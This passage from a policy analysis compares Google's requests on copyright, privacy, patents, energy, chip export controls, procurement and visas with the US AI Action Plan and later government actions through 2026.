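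Writers and visual artists are suing Google in California over AI training, and Shopifreaks' *Google argues AI training is fair use in a policy paper* (2026) reports suits from the music industry. Chegg, an education company, sued in February 2025, alleging that Google's AI summaries answer searches that used to bring visitors to its site.

Google restated its position in a policy paper on 25 June 2026. It called training on public web data a "transformative, non-expressive use", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*, and wanted the law to regulate outputs instead. Google had softened its tone toward publishers, to whom it had offered nothing in the 2025 filing. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reports that Google was testing ways to work with sites whose content keeps AI answers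 fresh and accurate, and that it said developers should let site owners refuse training through robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers.

### Publicly available personal data

Google asked for a federal privacy law that would replace differing state rules, exempt publicly available information, and treat public and anonymous data differently from data that identify a person. It also asked for federal regulation to encourage technologies that protect personal data during analysis. Without an exemption for public information, a developer who may copy a web page under copyright law might still break privacy law by copying the names on it.

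Many state privacy laws, including California's, already exempt publicly available information to some degree. Europe's general privacy law does not, so a developer there needs a legal basis to use even personal data that anyone can read. Google's request would thus mostly apply an existing American approach nationwide, and the hard part would be defining "publicly available". Clearview AI built a face-recognition service by collecting billions of photographs that anyone could open on public websites. People who post a photograph for friends rarely expect to end up in a searchable database of faces. Google doesn't say in the filing whether "publicly available" should cover such cases.

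Congress had debated national privacy bills for years without passing one. The Action Plan did not recommend that it try again, so this request also went unanswered. The plan mentioned privacy only as something that particular programs should respect.

### Government datasets

Google did better with a shorter request elsewhere in the filing, that the government release datasets useful for commercial training. The White House called high-quality data "a national strategic asset" and proposed several ways to provide more of it:

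- Federally funded researchers would have to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research, and agencies would consider a researcher's past data releases when judging new proposals.
- The National Science Foundation and the Energy Department would set up secure computing systems for work on restricted federal data, with an online portal to help people find their way in.
- The government would explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models.

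Much of this would serve scientists and statistical agencies under controlled access. Companies that want to download government records to train chatbots would gain less, so the plan *partly matched* the request.

### Challenging patents

Inter partes review lets a company ask the Patent Office to reconsider a granted patent. The challenger must use earlier patents or publications to show that the invention was not new or was obvious. If the challenger is reasonably likely to win on at least one claim, the office may open a review before its Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which normally decides within a year. Companies sued for infringement like the procedure because it is usually cheaper than contesting a patent's validity in court.

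The office may also refuse to review a patent. In its 2020 *Fintiv* decision, the board listed factors that can justify rejecting even a strong petition, chiefly that a court will soon try the same patent. Google asked the office to stop rejecting good petitions on such grounds, which Congress never wrote into the statute, and to keep the board staffed. The company recalled the flood of patents on ordinary tasks done "on a computer" and feared the same would happen with tasks done "with AI".

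Google's main number is an error rate that "may be nearly 40%" for software-related patents. The estimate comes from a 2013 article by Shawn Miller, so it predates almost all of today's AI patents, as well as *Alice*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that made many software patents easier to invalidate. It is fair evidence that examiners have struggled with software, but it doesn't measure how many AI patents are bad. Google also notes that the number of US patents granted to Chinese owners grew by over 30% in a year, but that figure covers every technology and doesn't measure patent quality.

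Google wanted this well before the AI Action Plan. In 2023 it told the Patent Office to withdraw proposals that would restrict inter partes reviews, as IPWatchdog's *Google Tells USPTO Proposed IPR Changes Would Stifle AI Innovation* (2023) reported. Then, too, it framed the issue as AI innovation, though the reviews help it challenge patents of every kind.

The Action Plan did not address the request, and the Patent Office was moving in the opposite direction. Two weeks before Google filed its submission, the office withdrew 2022 guidance that had limited *Fintiv* refusals. Google petitioned against a patent on 5 March 2025, and Law360's *Google LLC Inter Partes Review* (2025) lists the result as a discretionary denial. Law360 lists the same result for petitions Google filed in May and July. That autumn a new director, John Squires, rejected 13 petitions at once without explanation. He approved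 his first reviews about a month later.

In October 2025 the office proposed making the restrictions permanent. A challenger would have to promise not to raise the same kinds of objection in any other tribunal. The Innovation Alliance (2025), which speaks for patent owners, welcomed this as protection from "abusive and duplicative attacks". Its concern is legitimate, since an inventor may have to defend one patent against the same company in two places. But CCIA (2025), a technology trade group that counts Google as a member, said the rules would destroy the procedure. *NPRM News and Views*, published by Unified Patents, which works to deter weak patent suits, counted 97% of comments as opposed to the rules, or 90% excluding duplicates.

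The office had also begun to turn away challenges to patents more than about six years old, reasoning that their owners have "settled expectations". Most AI patents are still too new for that rule to protect them, but *Fintiv* already applies to them. A patent owner who sues in a fast court can use it to keep a doubtful AI patent out of review.

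## Energy, export controls and government purchasing

Google put electricity first in its filing, ahead of chips, data and regulation. It called a possible shortage of new supply "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. Google said the computing needed to train leading models had been doubling every six months, and the computing needed to run them for users would grow by orders of magnitude. It expected more efficient chips and software to offset only part of this growth, and said American power lines and permitting procedures were not ready for the rest.

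### How much power 40 GW is

Google cites one figure for the size of the problem, a projection that AI data centers would add nearly 40 gigawatts (GW) of power demand worldwide between 2024 and 2026. The projection comes from a March 2024 article by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, so it was a year old when Google submitted its comments. If that demand were constant, it would amount to about 350 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (40 GW × 8,760 hours).

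The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers consumed about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Google's figure would mean adding more than 70% of that total in two years, or 175 TWh a year. In November 2026 the IEA projected that consumption would reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, which implies growth of roughly 100 TWh a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

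Much of the gap may come from assuming constant use at full capacity. At an average of 60% of capacity, 40 GW uses 210 TWh a year, which is close to the IEA's pace. The projection looks high but not absurd. It is also global, although the argument is about American supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data center demand could triple by 2028, according to E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*.

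The IEA's November outlook only partly supports Google's diagnosis. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, but the agency also blames shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Faster permits would not ease the shortages of memory or chip packaging.

### Permits, land and the grid

Google wanted permitting and transmission reform, federal and state help to reduce the risk of investing in new kinds of generation, better use of existing lines, closer links between regional grids, and more training in the building trades. The submission named no energy source. According to The Washington Times (2025), a Google policy paper the following month favored geothermal, advanced nuclear and natural gas with carbon capture, along with payments or rules that get large users to cut consumption when the grid is strained.

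The White House *matched* Google's request on permits and went into more detail than Google had. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The Action Plan recommended new "categorical exclusions", which let a whole class of projects skip the detailed study, for data center work that normally has no significant effect. It would put more data centers on FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits on a published timetable. It also proposed to loosen rules under the clean air, clean water and toxic waste laws, and to explore a nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams.

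The White House also wanted data centers and their power plants on federal land, which Google had not requested. The Department of Energy (2025) had already asked for views on using its own sites for this, with replies due by 7 May.

The plan would weaken environmental review in some important respects. A large data center may have its own gas turbines, rows of diesel generators and a heavy demand for cooling water, and neighbors often first learn of these through review. The proposed wetlands permit would have to cover sites as large as a modern AI data center, and developers would not have to notify the government before construction. An exclusion from review is much easier to defend for a new building on an old industrial site than for a campus with its own power station.

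Critics on the other side thought the plan was too weak. Paige Lambermont, quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI action plan calls for dispatchable resources and grid upgrades*, said that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone". She wanted Congress to rewrite the main environmental laws for every kind of project. Google had also asked for broad reform, covering power for "other growing business applications" as well as data centers.

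The plan's section on the grid describes three stages. The first is to keep existing power plants open and draw on backup generators when demand peaks. The second is to move more electricity along existing routes, with upgraded lines and better management software, and to find ways for large users to cut back when supply is tight. The third is to connect new "dispatchable" sources, meaning plants that operators can turn up on demand, and to reform power markets to reward reliability.

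The second stage *matched* Google's request on existing lines, and a separate program to train electricians and other tradespeople matched its request on skills. The plan *partly matched* the request on new generation. It endorsed advanced geothermal and nuclear power, which Google was already buying, but described no way to share the investment risk. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* took the plan's word "dispatchable" to mean sources like coal and gas, and Utility Dive linked the passage to the administration's earlier moves to delay coal plant closures. The plan did not mention wind, solar or batteries.

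The AI Action Plan does not mention linking regional grids, which Google had requested. Regions reach peak demand at different times, so a region with spare power can supply a linked one that is short. But a long line may need approval from every state it crosses, including states that benefit little from it. Christina Hayes, who runs the advocacy group Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, responded to the plan by asking for the same ambition and investment in the grid that Trump was directing toward AI. Better wires on existing routes would help, but new routes would still be needed.

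### Who pays for the power

Google's filing does not discuss household electricity bills, which soon became the main political problem with data centers. The day before the Action Plan came out, PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest grid, announced that it would spend a record $16 billion to secure future power supplies. Utilities generally pass such costs on to their customers. In December 2025 Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google about its data centers, and Google (2026) replied by describing its "responsible growth policy".

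In early 2026 Trump had large technology companies sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. ITPro's *Google: we need more energy for AI* described the deal as an agreement that the companies would generate their own power, and reported Trump saying they would get the electricity they needed without raising costs for consumers. In *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Google promises to pay for all the power its data centers use and for any new infrastructure "directly driven by our growth".

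That is a real commitment, but the word "directly" limits it. In an auction like PJM's, buyers in the same area pay the same price for capacity. A new data center that raises demand can raise the price for every household in the area, even if the owner pays the data center's full bill. Adding new generation along with the data center addresses this price increase much better than paying the bill does.

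Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had said that the plan's measures were designed to take six months to a year. Eight months in, Google's president, Ruth Porat, still worried that the country was "not full throttle on energy" (Kearney, 2026, *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says*). The IEA still listed slow grid connections among the limits on growth in November.

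### The AI Diffusion rule

Google's request on export controls was aimed mainly at the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. Earlier controls had kept the best AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still try to get them through other countries or rent them in foreign data centers. The rule extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains:

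| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or double that with a US agreement; approved companies could get more |
| Three | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China | Effectively none |

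A large American cloud company could apply for blanket permission to build in most tier-two countries. In return, it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country. A company with a million chips could place up to 250,000 in tier two, but no more than 70,000 of them in India.

Google said that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It didn't explain these burdens in the filing, but promised a fuller analysis by 15 May. Google was most likely objecting to the rule's percentage limits, which would have restricted where it could build for years. Oracle (2025), a smaller cloud company, was far more explicit. It objected to volume limits, twice-yearly reports and rules that applied retroactively to existing data centers, and warned that much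 of the world would turn to Chinese technology.

The rule would arguably have helped Google as much as it hurt. SemiAnalysis argued that it made overseas deployment simpler for a few large, trusted companies, naming Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Local rivals in tier two would have faced national caps unless they passed a demanding security review. Before the rule, a single deal to supply chips to G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had taken months to negotiate. Biden officials also saw no evidence that China could offer an alternative by exporting AI chips in large numbers while its own companies were still short of them.

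*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) found that Google's competitors all wanted changes to the export controls, but only Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips. Anthropic asked for lower tier-two allowances and a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into tier one if they committed to democratic principles in their use of AI. Microsoft also wanted a larger tier one, but it defended the security standards for data centers and wanted more money to enforce them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) how Polish leaders asked why their country was in tier two just as Microsoft was investing $700 million there.

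Google agreed with Microsoft about enforcement. It asked the government to fund and modernize the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and suggested that the bureau use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. It also wanted faster licensing. These requests are sensible whatever one thinks of the tiers, because a small office with slow procedures delays legitimate exports and lets smuggling go undetected.

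On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). But the department published no formal notice, and the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulations had not changed. The department did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, and exporters had no replacement rule in the meantime.

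### Selling more and checking harder

The administration had abandoned the Diffusion rule before the Action Plan appeared, and the plan does not mention it. Part of the plan's export policy matched Google's request for commercial diplomacy to promote American AI abroad. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications, which federal lenders and diplomats would help sell to friendly countries. The department began seeking comments on the program in October 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

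The rest of the policy was stricter. The White House proposed exploring location checks built into advanced chips, so that the seller or the government could tell if a chip had ended up in a prohibited country. It wanted new controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing controls covered the main machines but left out many of their parts. It also threatened allies with tariffs and other measures if their companies sold products that American companies were barred from exporting.

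Apart from the location checks, little of this would directly affect a cloud company, so it does not contradict Google's request for "balanced" controls. On enforcement, the White House recommended closer work with intelligence agencies and more inspections where smuggling was likely. It did not recommend more money for BIS or faster licenses, so that request is *partly matched*.

### Chip exports since the plan

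In January 2026 the administration relaxed its policy on exporting AI chips to China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licenses for powerful AI chips, but it now reviews applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Morgan Lewis notes that the government raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time. The rule in the Federal Register requires the exporter to certify that American supply is sufficient and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The law firm Pillsbury adds that sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States.

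Anthropic had asked for the opposite. It wanted to ban even the H20, which is considerably less powerful than the H200. The change was less of a problem for Google because the supply conditions protect American chip buyers, and Google is one of the largest.

The November 2026 rule, which deals with remote access to computing power, moved back toward restriction. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

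Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across linked sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

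The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears diversion to China. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for chips going to companies with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transaction. Google can therefore expand in Singapore without the license that a Singaporean competitor needs. It no longer faces limits based on percentages of its global capacity, but it does have to know who ultimately owns its cloud customers. For a large American provider, this is probably better than the Diffusion rule.

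The request for a stronger BIS has fared worse. Google wanted a well-resourced specialist bureau, but BIS left other departments to write the November rule, its most important of the year. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

### What the government buys

Google's purchasing requests were meant to help it get into a market where others were ahead. It asked agencies to buy AI and cloud services from several vendors, require the products to work together, and make it easy to move data between them. It also wanted the government to act against restrictive licensing and bundling, and to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors". The filing doesn't name any, but Microsoft, whose software runs much of the federal government, is the obvious target. Google had complained to the European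 Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing in September 2024.

Google's argument against relying on a single supplier is clearly self-interested, but it is still a good one. An agency that depends on one supplier has little power to negotiate and may lose everything at once if that supplier suffers a breach. Google's call for the government to mandate open data standards and interoperability is striking, though, because it prefers voluntary standards elsewhere in the filing.

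The second request concerned security approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that agencies can reuse one assessment, but a company may still have to satisfy each agency separately. Google proposed requiring agencies to accept existing approvals and replacing much of the paperwork with automated monitoring. Lastly, it asked agencies not to create special purchasing rules "just because a system includes AI components".

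The Action Plan *matched* Google's request for multi-vendor buying, at least for models. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, would manage an "AI procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among multiple models and adapt them to its needs. The plan does not mention bundling or FedRAMP. Google's request for faster approval therefore went *unanswered*, although FedRAMP had announced its own overhaul eleven days after Google filed.

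The White House contradicted Google on special rules for AI. The plan would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological ...". Other software, such as spreadsheets and databases, faces no comparable test. Trump put the policy into effect the same day with his order on "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. The order does not name the developer, but Google's Gemini had become notorious for such images in February 2024.

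It is reasonable to want a government tool to be neutral, but people disagree about which answers are neutral, and the customer judging them is a political administration. The order eases this problem by letting vendors comply partly through disclosure, such as sharing the standing instructions they give a model. But it also makes a vendor pay the costs of removing its system if the government cancels a contract over a violation.

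The test has not kept Google from winning government business. Nine days before the plan appeared, the Defense Department awarded Google an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototypes of frontier AI in "warfighting and enterprise domains", with completion expected in July 2026. The department committed only $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about 1% of that maximum, according to the notice reproduced by EnvZone. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements, consistent with the multi-vendor approach Google had recommended. In August 2025 the GSA announced that agencies could buy a package called Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency, a price that makes sense only as a way to win users. That December the Pentagon chose Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.

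### Researchers and visas

Google also asked for wider access to computing power, data and models for scientists, and for more partnerships with the national laboratories. The White House *matched* this in its plan by backing the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academics access to companies' computers and models, and by proposing a financial market in which startups and universities could buy computing time without long contracts. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) followed in December. Google also made a cautious request that agencies use their existing powers, "where practicable", to help companies recruit and keep foreign AI experts. This went *unanswered* in the plan, which covers training for American workers at length but does not discuss immigration. Two months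 after the plan, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad.
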